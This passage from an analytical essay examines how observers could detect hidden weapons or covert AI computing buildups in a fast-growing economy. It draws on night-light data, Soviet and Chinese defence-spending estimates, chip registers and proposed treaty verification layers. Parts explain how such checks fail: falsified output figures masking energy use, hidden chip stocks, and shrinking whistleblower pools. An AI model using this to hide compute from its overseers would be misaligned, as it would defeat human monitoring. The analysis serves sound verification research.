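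The 3 percent is low partly because noise in the light measurements weakens the relation. After correcting for the noise, Henderson and colleagues estimated that light in low- and middle-income countries grows by about 1.15 percent for every 1 percent of true growth in income. That is close enough to one for light per unit of output to be a useful ratio today. But different assumptions about the reliability of the better national statistics gave estimates from 1.03 to 1.72 percent. If output grows by 3 percent a year, light per unit of output would rise by 0.1 percent a year at the low end of this range and 2.2 percent at the high end. If output grows by 30 percent a year, it would rise by 0.9 or 21 percent.

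Their estimates also imply that, over 13 years, a country's growth in light typically differed by more than a third from what its income growth would predict. One reason is that making more steel produces more visible light than making more software. Only large discrepancies stand out from this much noise, but some were large. Myanmar's government reported growth of 10.0 percent a year, while the estimate from light was 3.3 percent. For the 30 countries with the weakest statistics, Henderson and colleagues gave the two figures roughly equal weight, which put Myanmar at 6.5 percent. In Burundi, the economy shrank by 0.7 percent a year according to official figures but grew by 2.9 percent according to the estimate from light.

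An outlier can have an innocent cause. Henderson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund study of Jamaica in the 1990s, when official growth averaged 0.3 percent a year. Electricity consumption suggested that true growth was 2.7 percentage points higher, and the study attributed the gap to small businesses outside the official statistics. If electricity use kept pace with true output, electricity per unit of reported output rose by about 30 percent over the decade, which a hidden weapons industry could also have caused.

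Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used light to look for deliberate exaggeration of GDP growth. The study compares democracies and autocracies among 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House's measure of political freedom. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies, and Martinez inferred that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government reporting 2.7 percent growth when the true rate is 2 percent.

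Martinez found that the gap remained after accounting for many other ways autocracies might differ from democracies, including economic structure and level of development. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. Differences in street lighting would not easily explain that pattern, so exaggeration probably accounts for at least part of the gap.

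The exact figure of 35 percent is less certain. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found that the relation between light and growth varies substantially from country to country, which makes any single elasticity doubtful. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used light to decide how much weight to give various Chinese indicators. Their results were consistent with China growing faster than its government reported, the opposite of what Martinez found for autocracies in general. Both findings can be right, because Martinez estimated an average over many countries. An observer of one country can't rely on that average.

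Lighting technology changes too. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) reports that light from the United States has been declining while real GDP has grown by about 2 percent a year. The paper suggests that LED lamps and concern about light pollution may be responsible. The older satellites also produced blurry images that were poorly calibrated from one year to the next. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) corrected the data for 1992–2023 and found that the corrected version predicted local development better, particularly changes over time. Some of the noise in the earlier studies therefore came from the instruments, and observers can reduce it.

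### A ratio that keeps accelerating

Financial economists use a ratio to judge whether share prices are outrunning the profits that companies pay out. Both prices and dividends grow in a healthy economy, so a rising price alone doesn't reveal a bubble. The test in Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, looks for explosive behaviour in the ratio of prices to dividends. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

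*R*ₜ = μ + δ*R*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where *R*ₜ is the ratio at time *t*, μ is a constant and εₜ is noise. If δ is below 1, the ratio tends to return to a normal level, and if it equals 1, the ratio wanders. If δ is above 1, every departure from normal tends to grow larger, which is the sign of a bubble. The test fits the equation to many stretches of the data, with different start and end dates, and looks for the stretch with the strongest evidence that δ exceeds 1. This matters because a bubble that has already burst can make the whole record look stable.

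Total electricity use in an economy growing steadily by 30 percent a year would fit this equation with δ equal to 1.3. An observer who applied the test to this total would therefore classify the whole economy as explosive. Testing electricity use per unit of output instead should give a positive result only if electricity use grows faster than output.

In this illustration, a buildup's energy use starts at 1 percent of ordinary energy use and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 30 percent a year. The buildup's operators report no output.

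| Year | Size of the buildup, compared with year 1 | Energy per unit of output, above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 5.6% |
| 6 | 32 | 8.6% |

The excess grows by about 54 percent a year, so δ is about 1.54. But with noise of 2.8 percent in the ratio, the excess doesn't reach twice the noise until the fifth year, when the buildup is 16 times its original size. The test would need more frequent readings to be much use here. It is also the wrong test for a site that appears all at once and then keeps a constant share, because the ratio jumps once and stops rising.

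Phillips and colleagues present such methods as warning systems for central banks. Dividends are hard to overstate because they are cash payments, and shareholders would notice if a company reported paying more than it did. Observers of a buildup may have less reliable data, because a government that is hiding one can exaggerate its output, which lowers the ratio of energy use to reported output. If it reports 2.7 percent growth when true growth is 2 percent, its output figure is 0.7 percent too high after a year. If it exaggerates growth by the same proportion when true growth is 30 percent, it reports 40.5 percent, and its output figure is 8 percent too high. A hidden site could then use over 7 percent of the country's energy without raising that ratio.

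### When the mix of industries changes

Even with honest figures, the ratio can change because the economy starts making different things. Suppose one sector uses three units of energy per unit of output, everything else uses one, and the sector grows from 10 to 20 percent of output. The national ratio is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of output:

before: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2
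after: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

It rises by 17 percent with nothing hidden. A secret site would have to use one-seventh of all energy to have the same effect.

Such shifts also happen today, but slowly. If the sector grows by 6 percent a year and everything else by 3 percent, the change in the example takes 28 years and adds about half a percent a year to the ratio. If the sector doubles every year while everything else grows by 30 percent, the same change takes less than two years and adds more than 8 percent a year, twice as much as the 4 percent site.

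The shift towards metals in Binder's model, from 0.6 to 6.7 percent of output, could have an even larger effect. If making metals took ten times as much energy per dollar as everything else (an invented figure), this shift alone would raise the national ratio by about half. Growth in less energy-intensive industries would lower the ratio and could hide a real buildup.

### Comparing like with like

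One remedy is to calculate the ratio for each sector separately. In the example, the energy-intensive sector still uses three units per unit of output and everything else still uses one, so neither ratio moves. This requires current and fairly accurate figures for every sector's energy use and output. An observer could also use the sector figures to calculate the expected national ratio. If the energy-intensive sector actually uses 3.3 units rather than the assumed 3, the expected ratio is about 4 percent too low, and the observer may suspect a hidden site that doesn't exist.

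These energy intensities change at very different speeds. The 2026 forecasts imply that the world's electricity use per unit of output will rise by only about half a percent. Electricity per unit of computing changes much faster. It falls by 37 percent a year if computing per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration. If an observer knows only that this growth is between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold, their baseline will be uncertain by about 6 percent in either direction after one year.

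The uncertainty is much smaller if the observer knows which chips a site contains. Suppose a data centre declares 50,000 chips of a type that draws 1.5 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server. The servers should draw about 75 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the meter shows 150, they are using twice the expected power, and growth elsewhere in the economy can't explain the difference. The observer needs a reliable meter and a way to check the type of chip, since an owner could hide extra chips by declaring an older, less efficient model.

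Using regional ratios makes a site's share larger, as using smaller accounts does in subtraction, but regional data are hard to find. Henderson and colleagues note that almost no countries publish GDP for individual cities and electricity figures are generally unavailable below the national level. Satellite light data are available nearly everywhere, but they are a poor guide to changes in local output. The table gives results from Gibson and colleagues for 2012–2019, based on newer and sharper satellite data.

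| Areas compared | Extra GDP growth that goes with 1% more growth in light | Variation in GDP that light explains |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2,342 counties and districts | 0.18% | 7% |
| China, 31 provinces | 0.66% | 29% |
| United States, 3,109 counties | 0.18% | 5% |
| United States, 50 states and Washington, DC | 0.07% | 2% |

In China, an observer who used the provincial relation to estimate a county's growth from its light would overestimate that growth nearly fourfold. In the United States, the same approach would underestimate it. Satellites can also miss a site altogether. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers lit up dark wilderness with a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, and the older satellites detected the light on only half the nights. A windowless data centre could use a great deal of electricity and give off very little light.

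Comparing a place with similar places removes changes that affect all of them, such as the spread of LED lamps. In Henderson and colleagues' example from southern Madagascar, the town of Ilakaka was completely dark in satellite images until 1998, when someone discovered sapphires and rubies nearby. Over the next five years its lights spread and brightened, while those of Ihosy, another town in the area, did not. A general improvement in the satellites would have made both towns look brighter.

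The observer subtracts the average change in the comparison group from the change in the place of interest. Suppose one region's energy per unit of output rises by 12 percent and the average rise in five similar regions is 8 percent. The excess is 4 percentage points. If ordinary regions differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 points, the excess has a standard error of 3.3 points and could easily be chance. Adding more comparison regions could not reduce the error below 3 points. In an economy that is reorganising quickly, regions would probably differ by more than 3 points, and some of the comparison regions might contain buildups of their own.

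Comparing several ratios can narrow down the cause. A shift towards metals should raise both electricity use and ore deliveries per unit of output, while a hidden data centre should raise only electricity use. If every ratio with output in the denominator falls at once, the output figure may be wrong. The observer needs each series for the same places and dates, and needs to understand what else could change it.

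Each additional ratio soon helps less, because many indicators contain much of the same information. In the part of Henderson and colleagues' data that included electricity consumption, light explained 76 percent of the variation in GDP within countries, counting changes common to all countries in a given year. Adding electricity raised this only to 78 percent. More ratios also mean more false alarms. If an observer tracks ten independent ratios, each with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent a year, at least one will give a false alarm in about 18 percent of years.

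## Shares of the economy and rank among peers

A relative share is one actor's or activity's fraction of a total, such as a company's part of the world's AI chips or the military's part of a country's output. Because it is a ratio, growth that the actor has in common with everyone else cancels out. Both figures are in the same units, so the observer doesn't have to estimate an elasticity. The total doesn't have to be very accurate either. If it is 10 percent too high, a share of 5 percent will look like about 4.5 percent, while in an estimate made by subtraction the same error could be twice the actor's capacity. A share can show that a known actor is growing unusually fast, but the observer has to know what belongs to the actor, so this method can't reveal one that nobody has noticed.

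### How a share moves

Let *B* be the size of a buildup and *R* the size of everything else. The buildup's share is *B*/(*B* + *R*), but its odds, *B*/*R*, are easier to work with. If the buildup grows at rate *b* and everything else at rate *r*, both compounded continuously, then after *t* years

odds = starting odds × exp((*b* − *r*)*t*).

The odds therefore grow at the difference between the two rates, *b* − *r*. For a small buildup, the odds and the share are almost equal, so the share doubles in about ln 2/(*b* − *r*) years. By then the buildup has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*b*/(*b* − *r*)</sup>.

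Suppose, as an illustration, that a small buildup grows by 60 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of everything else | Years until the share doubles | Size of the buildup by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6 | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 3.3 | 4.8 times |
| 40% | 5.2 | 11 times |
| 50% | 10.7 | 156 times |
| 60% | never | – |

An observer who raises the alarm when the actor's share doubles would catch this buildup at about twice its original size in an economy growing by 3 percent a year, but at more than eleven times its original size in one growing by 40 percent. Early signs would also be weaker in the fast economy. After one year, a share of 1 percent would have risen to 1.55 percent in the slow economy but only 1.14 percent in the fast one. A 10 percent error in measuring the actor could hide most of the smaller rise.

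The buildup's share of the economy can also fall while the buildup grows. If the buildup grows by 30 percent a year and the rest of the economy by 40 percent, then after five years the buildup is 3.7 times as large, but its share has dropped by almost a third. Whether the smaller share is reassuring depends on what the buildup threatens.

### When the share matters and when the amount does

The best argument for watching the share is that an attacker's chances depend on the forces opposing it. Suppose an attacker spends 1 percent of the world's output on weapons and the defenders spend 5 percent. If the economy grows fivefold and both keep their shares, the attacker will have five times as many weapons, which would set off an alarm set at a fixed amount, but it will be no closer to winning because the defenders will also have five times as many.

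This argument holds only if the defenders' spending grows with the economy. A government in a boom might increase its defence budget by 10 percent a year because that seems generous by past standards. If the attacker's spending kept pace with an economy growing by 40 percent a year, its strength relative to the defenders would double in about three years, while its share of output stayed the same.

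The best argument for watching the absolute amount is that people, cities and farmland don't multiply when output does. A warhead destroys a city whether the world economy is large or small. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an actor spends a thousandth of the world's output on missiles and has enough of them to destroy 20 cities. If world output grows 40 percent a year and the actor's missile force grows with it, after five years it has enough to destroy more than 100. If its enemy has 100 large cities throughout, the actor can now destroy all of them instead of a fifth, even though its spending is still the same share of output.

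Defenders can respond by spending more, but they may have to outspend the attacker. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren recalls Pentagon studies of the cost of defending American industry against Soviet nuclear attack. According to the writer Fred Kaplan, whom Noren cites, to protect 70 percent of its industry the United States would have had to spend $3 for every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attack forces. Matching Soviet spending dollar for dollar would have protected only 40 percent. So even where relative spending is the right measure, equal growth on both sides can keep the defender in a very bad position.

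The share therefore seems to be the better measure for a contest of factories, robots or conventional armies, while the absolute amount seems better for nuclear or biological weapons. Whether Kumar and Manning's moving threshold for AI models is better than a fixed one depends on the same distinction. Military budgets pay for both kinds of weapon, so they are a useful test of what we can learn from shares.

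### Constant shares in the Soviet Union

The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers sent to the National Security Council, put Soviet defence spending at about 14 percent of national output. The share had stayed roughly constant since 1965 because defence spending and the economy had grown at about the same rate. But spending at constant prices had doubled, and the long-range missile force had grown from just over 200 launchers to almost 1,400.

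An observer who watched only the defence share would have missed this sevenfold increase. Economic growth explains only part of it, because the government also changed what it bought. The number of American cities had not risen to match, so the case is good evidence for watching amounts as well as shares.

The trend in a share also depends on the total it is measured against. CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) reported that defence had been taking a shrinking part of Soviet output for a decade, even as spending grew by about 3 percent a year. The same report estimated that, in 1973 dollars, the cost of Soviet programmes rose from $72 billion in 1964 to $93 billion in 1974, while American spending fell from $87 billion to $79 billion. The Soviet share of the two countries' combined total therefore rose from 45 to 54 percent. That share is closer to a measure of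 relative strength than the share of a country's own output, which measures its effort.

Military activity can be easier to detect as a share of one sector than as a share of the whole economy. In the 1980s, weapons purchases took no more than 7 percent of Soviet output but over 25 percent of machinery production, the sector where Freeman's analysts had looked for secret equipment. This measure works less well when the mix of industries changes. If a military initially bought a quarter of all machinery, its purchases then kept pace with total output, and machinery's share of output grew as much as in Binder's model, the military's share of machinery would fall to 1.6 percent, which would look like disarmament.

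### How prices change a share

To calculate the defence share, an analyst has to put a price on everything the economy produces, from missiles to bread and haircuts, and different prices give different shares for the same goods. In its 1975 report, the CIA calculated that defence took 7 percent of Soviet output in 1973 at rouble prices and 10 percent at American prices. One reason was that Soviet soldiers earned very little. Their pay made up 25 percent of military spending in roubles, but would have made up 45 percent at American rates. Soviet factories were also relatively good at making weapons and bad at making consumer goods, so weapons were relatively cheap in roubles.

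Changes in relative prices affect the share through the same arithmetic as growth. If military prices double relative to other prices, the ratio of military spending to the rest of the economy doubles, and a share of 7 percent becomes 13 percent. A doubling of the armed forces would raise the share by the same amount, so an analyst cannot tell the two apart from the share alone.

Something like this happened in 1976, when the CIA roughly doubled its rouble estimate of Soviet defence spending for 1975 and raised its estimate of defence's share of the Soviet economy from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It did so after one of its analysts and one from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency obtained secret Soviet figures on defence costs, according to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a *Business Week* investigation. A Department of Defense (1975) memo had already judged a share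 of 10 to 20 percent much more likely than the CIA's original range.

Noren writes that about 90 percent of the increase came from a new understanding of rouble prices and costs, and little from the discovery of larger programmes. The agency hardly changed its estimates of the size of Soviet forces and what they would cost in dollars. It had concluded that the Soviet Union was putting far more effort than previously thought into making much the same weapons.

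Critics doubted that prices explained so much. The table gives *Business Week*'s breakdown of the estimates for 1975, in billions of roubles. The figures for weapons and construction are the totals minus the other items.

| Item | Before the revision | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
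| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

A senior CIA official had told Congress that Soviet military industry was about half as efficient as the agency had thought. That would double the cost of weapons, but the cost estimate for weapons and construction nearly quadrupled. The critics suspected that analysts had also underestimated the number or quality of the weapons. In 1973, for instance, Israel had captured Soviet armoured vehicles that were more advanced than expected. Some at the CIA replied that the pricing error was largest for advanced weapons. The critics were right that halved efficiency could not explain the whole increase, but this does not show that analysts had underestimated the number or quality of the weapons.

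The trend also depended on the prices used. At constant 1970 prices, the CIA found that defence had taken 13 to 14 percent of output every year since 1965. At current prices, the share had risen to between 14 and 16 percent by the early 1980s, because defence costs had apparently risen faster than other costs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, a 1986 joint report by the two intelligence agencies put the share at 12 to 14 percent in the early 1970s and 15 to 17 percent in the early 1980s, and attributed the rise to military spending growing faster than the economy. "Roughly constant" therefore fits the CIA's constant-price estimates, while the others show a moderate rise.

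The analysts also did not always know how fast the amount was growing. Noren recounts that they kept reporting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year until a review found that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. The agency announced this in 1983. Over those seven years, an economy growing by 40 percent a year would have become more than ten times as large.

Relative prices would probably change much faster in such an economy. Suppose an actor always spends 1 percent of total output on robots, everything else grows by 40 percent a year, and the price of robots halves every two years relative to other prices. After four years, the actor buys about 15 times as many robots as at the start. Its robot purchases are still 1 percent of total output at current prices, but nearly 4 percent at the original prices. The observer could count robots instead, but would face the same problem in deciding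 how many old robots equal one new one.

### China's steady share

China offers a longer record of military spending keeping a steady share of a fast-growing economy. In *Ten-year review of China's defence budget*, Su and Liang (2023) of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, report that China's spending rose in real terms by 122 percent from 1993 to 2002, 152 percent from 2003 to 2012, and 63 percent from 2013 to 2022. They find that it grew largely in step with the economy rather than with international tensions. From 2013 to 2022, it stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent of GDP.

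SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, or 1.7 percent of GDP, the same share as its average for 2016–2024. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, by the Washington research organisation CSIS, finds that the share has been at or below about 2 percent for more than two decades. Real spending rose 3.9-fold over the 19 years to 2025, from $86 billion to $335 billion. If the economy grew 40 percent a year and the military's share of GDP stayed constant, the same increase would take about four years.

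People have used the low share to argue that China's spending is not excessive. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) publication responds to Western worries about the size of the budget by noting that its share of GDP is small and has tended to decline. It also shows the official budget more than doubling, from 284 billion to 601 billion yuan. Both facts are correct, but the share measures the burden on China's economy, and China's neighbours were worried about its forces.

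Military spending as a share of GDP also leaves out how fast other countries are growing. Between 2016 and 2025, real military spending rose by 62 percent in China, 41 percent in the world as a whole and 11 percent in the United States, according to SIPRI. These rates imply that American spending fell from about 4.1 times China's to 2.8 times. If one country's economy grew by 30 percent a year while its rivals' grew by 3 percent, and all of them kept spending 2 percent of GDP on their militaries, its military spending relative to theirs would double every three years.

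Military spending as a share of GDP shows when a country turns its economy towards war. Ukraine's rose from 3.7 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2025, and Poland's from 1.9 to 4.5 percent. But in a large economy, a rounded share can hide large differences in spending. A figure that rounds to 1.7 percent may be anywhere from 1.65 to 1.75 percent, which for China is a range of about $20 billion, more than Taiwan's entire 2025 military budget of $18.2 billion.

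### Disputes over the Chinese figures

Estimates of China's military spending have long varied widely. In the 1990s they ranged from $20 billion to $140 billion, according to Wang's *The Military Expenditure of China, 1989-1998*, the study on which SIPRI based its method. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* cites recent estimates ranging from $290 billion to $700 billion.

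Estimates of China's military spending differ partly because they count different things. The official budget for 2025 was about $247 billion, which leaves out the paramilitary police, the coast guard and some military research. SIPRI includes these, and its estimates are usually about 1.4 times the official figure. The Pentagon thinks true spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. At the top of that range, military spending would be about 2.0 percent of GDP.

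SIPRI's *Sources and methods* describes estimating research spending as "educated guesswork". Some of SIPRI's methods could also make the share look steadier than it was. For 2007–2018, SIPRI assumed that military construction outside the official budget grew at the economy's average rate, and it estimates extra research as a share of the government's science budget. A secret surge in either would not appear in the figures. These items are a minority of the total, so the effect on the long trend is probably small.

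Changes in method matter more over short periods. *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) lowered SIPRI's estimate of China's 2019 military spending by 142 billion yuan, to 1,660 billion. That reduced the spending's share of GDP from 1.9 to 1.7 percent, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021). The correction was as large as the share's full range between 2013 and 2022.

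The higher estimates depend largely on how analysts convert yuan into dollars. *Estimating China’s Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) uses World Bank figures for 2017 to illustrate the problem. A dollar then traded for about 6.8 yuan. Across the whole economy, 4.2 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar did in the United States, because wages and many local goods were cheaper. But it took 9.3 yuan to buy the machinery and equipment that a dollar bought in the United States. A billion yuan spent on equipment is worth $238 million at the general rate but only $108 million at the equipment rate.

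Using separate conversion rates for pay, operations and equipment, Fravel and colleagues estimate that China's military spending in 2024 was equivalent to $471 billion. That is about 36 percent of comparable American spending, which they put at $1.3 trillion, including veterans' benefits and other items outside the Pentagon's budget. AEI puts China's budget at up to three times the published figure, as large as America's. Fravel and colleagues object that the highest estimates include items for China that they leave out for the United States, and apply the general conversion rate to weapons. Their case for comparing like with like is convincing, but their equipment rate is less certain because it dates from 2017 and China may now make more of its advanced equipment cheaply at home.

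The choice of exchange rate does not affect the share of GDP, because SIPRI divides military spending in yuan by GDP in yuan. The share is therefore more reliable than any dollar figure, though it is less informative about the threat to other countries.

### Rank

Observers can also rank actors by size and look for one that has moved up or is far larger than its peers. Ranking requires even less precision than calculating a share. Estimates of China's military spending differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, but nearly all put it second in the world, below the United States' $954 billion and well above Russia's $190 billion. If all actors grow at the same rate, their order stays the same, so observers don't need a growth forecast or the economy's total size.

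Rank is limited as a measure because it depends more on the gaps between actors than on what any of them does. In SIPRI's list, Britain fell from fourth to sixth place in 2025 after cutting its spending by 2 percent, because Germany and India were close behind. Spain raised its spending by 50 percent and moved up only two places, to fifteenth. China could nearly triple its spending without changing rank if U.S. spending stayed the same.

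In a fast-growing economy, an actor can grow to many times its original size before it overtakes the one above it. Suppose the second-largest actor starts as far behind the leader as China is now and grows by 60 percent a year. If the leader grows by 3 percent a year, the second-largest actor overtakes it after 2.4 years, at three times its original size. If the leader grows by 40 percent a year, overtaking it takes almost eight years, and the second-largest actor is by then about 39 times its original size.

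Comparing sizes directly is better than comparing ranks alone. CSIS notes that China was the second-largest military spender in the Indo-Pacific in 2000, behind Japan. It has since moved up just one place, but in 2025 it spent more than the next 22 countries in the region combined. SIPRI cautions that its data are better for following one country over time than for close comparisons between countries, because governments define military spending differently. Those differences matter when comparing Britain with Germany, but they hardly affect a lead as large as China's.

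A gap in size is a useful warning only if ordinary actors are fairly similar. In this illustration, an observer watches 100 ordinary construction projects and investigates any that is more than ten times the median size. The logarithms of the project sizes follow a bell curve, and the first column gives its standard deviation, which measures how unequal the projects are.

| Inequality of project sizes | Typical size of the largest, compared with the median | Ordinary projects that the rule flags |
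|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.0 | 12 times | 1 in 94 |
| 1.5 | 43 times | 1 in 16 |

When there is little inequality in project size, a project ten times the median is almost certainly unusual. At the highest level of inequality in the table, an observer should expect six of every hundred ordinary projects to be that large, and a dangerous project could be 40 times the median without being the largest.

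Fast growth could produce this inequality quickly. Suppose each builder keeps its own growth rate, unrelated to its starting size, and these rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Inequality would then take about 70 years to rise from 0.5 to 1.5. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the same rise would take about seven years. Builders might not keep their rates for that long, but industries expand at very different speeds in Binder's model, so some increase in inequality seems likely.

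Narrower peer groups, such as data centres of the same age, can help, but they help least with the largest projects, which have few peers or none. New AI data centres break the size record so often that a rule to investigate any site bigger than last year's largest would keep flagging ordinary commercial projects. Meta's Hyperion would rank among the largest data centres whether Meta used it for advertising, for research or for something it wanted to hide.

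## Registers, supply-chain tracking and inspections

With a register, authorities don't need to know how much industrial growth is normal. They list all the capacity that could be dangerous, track its key components from the factory to the place of use, and treat anything missing from the list as suspect. This test works the same way whether the economy is growing by 3 percent a year or doubling, and it doesn't flag a listed data centre even if it is the largest in the world. However, unlike satellite searches, a register requires cooperation from the people who make and own the equipment.

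A delay in registering chips leaves a larger share of them unlisted when the stock grows faster. If new chips appear on the register a week after they start operating, about 0.06 percent of the stock is unlisted at any time when it grows by 3 percent a year, and 1.3 percent when it doubles every year. Authorities can avoid most of this error by registering each chip before it leaves the factory.

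Clerical errors also increase as the register grows. If one record in 10,000 is wrong, a register of 20 million chips contains 2,000 errors, and if the register doubles every year for five years, it will contain 64,000. But unlike plutonium in solution, chips are separate items with serial numbers, so investigators can resolve each discrepancy individually.

### From the factory to the data centre

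AI chips are unusually well suited to supply-chain tracking. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing hardware as one of the most promising places to check on AI developers, partly because advanced AI requires it. Only a few companies design the chips, and only a few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

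The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the treaty scenario mentioned at the start, contains one detailed proposal. The group, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how each country would check on the other.

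1. The two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to make sure they do.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect.
4. They install equipment there that shows both sides what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to develop.
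5. Auditors at the factories check that all new chips go to licensed data centres as well.

Some checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Later, chips could confirm their location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Neither check depends on how many other chips exist.

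Existing controls are much weaker than this. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled through the end of 2025 amount to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

### Six layers of checks

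A list of chips doesn't show how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses are genuine and follow the rules, and they must confirm that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of checks, based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews.

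| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they have run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors check that declared work adds up to all the work the chips did | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
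| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They expect the three technical layers to remain unreliable until research makes substantial progress, but think the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation. They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. Their proposals cover only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

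Six layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and all six are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 98 percent. If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the other three, the chance falls to 75 percent, even if the two groups are independent of each other.

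Automation could also weaken the layers that rely on staff. Explosive growth would come from machines replacing workers, so a typical site would probably have fewer people who could report violations. If each of 200 employees at an illegal site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, but with 20 employees it is 18 percent.

The sensor layer resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant. Inspectors take the number of chip-hours a data centre had available, subtract those used for work they have checked, and see whether enough remain for a violation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose similar accounts that would log every computing job at AI companies, to verify that the companies are using less of their computing power to make AI more capable. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about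 6 percent.

A 6 percent error may be good enough for that purpose, but it would be too large to rule out a single forbidden training run. If the error were 6 percent of a company's total capacity, it would have been about 104,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in under three months. As with plutonium, the same percentage error is a larger absolute amount every year.

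### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American effort to prevent it are competent. A reader quotes the result in a comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a post about the scenario's open questions.

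The group gives this range an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure, with a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers only what China could obtain without leaving *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might still have strong suspicions. Alexander gives a similar figure as a share of chips found, reporting that the group expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

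The recent record suggests that these estimates may be optimistic. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for smuggling through 2025 equals about 1.4 to 8 percent of the world's capacity, so its low end matches the top of the scenario's range. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had several years and faced only one government's export controls, while the scenario has two governments tracking chips together. Still, the scenario's estimates depend on governments controlling chips more competently than any has so far. In the same post, *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

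The group mainly argues that a covert project would fall too far behind to matter. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of its rivals' computing power would need 36 years to make the progress they could make in one, or 12 to 64 years across Larsen's interval. This rough extrapolation is consistent with Alexander's report that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

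If the register worked, growth would further widen the gap between registered and hidden chips. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 0.75 percent of the total. If the rest doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same, its share would fall to about 0.02 percent in five years. But if one in a thousand new chips went missing on the way from the factory, the hidden stock would grow by another 6.2 million over the same period. Tracking new chips is therefore more important during a boom than finding the few old ones that remain hidden.

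Critics doubt that computing power is the right thing to compare. The plan makes all AI research public, so a covert project would get new ideas without doing the research itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the example of a method that lets AI models keep learning after release. If researchers discovered one, it would greatly benefit the economy, but it would also be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

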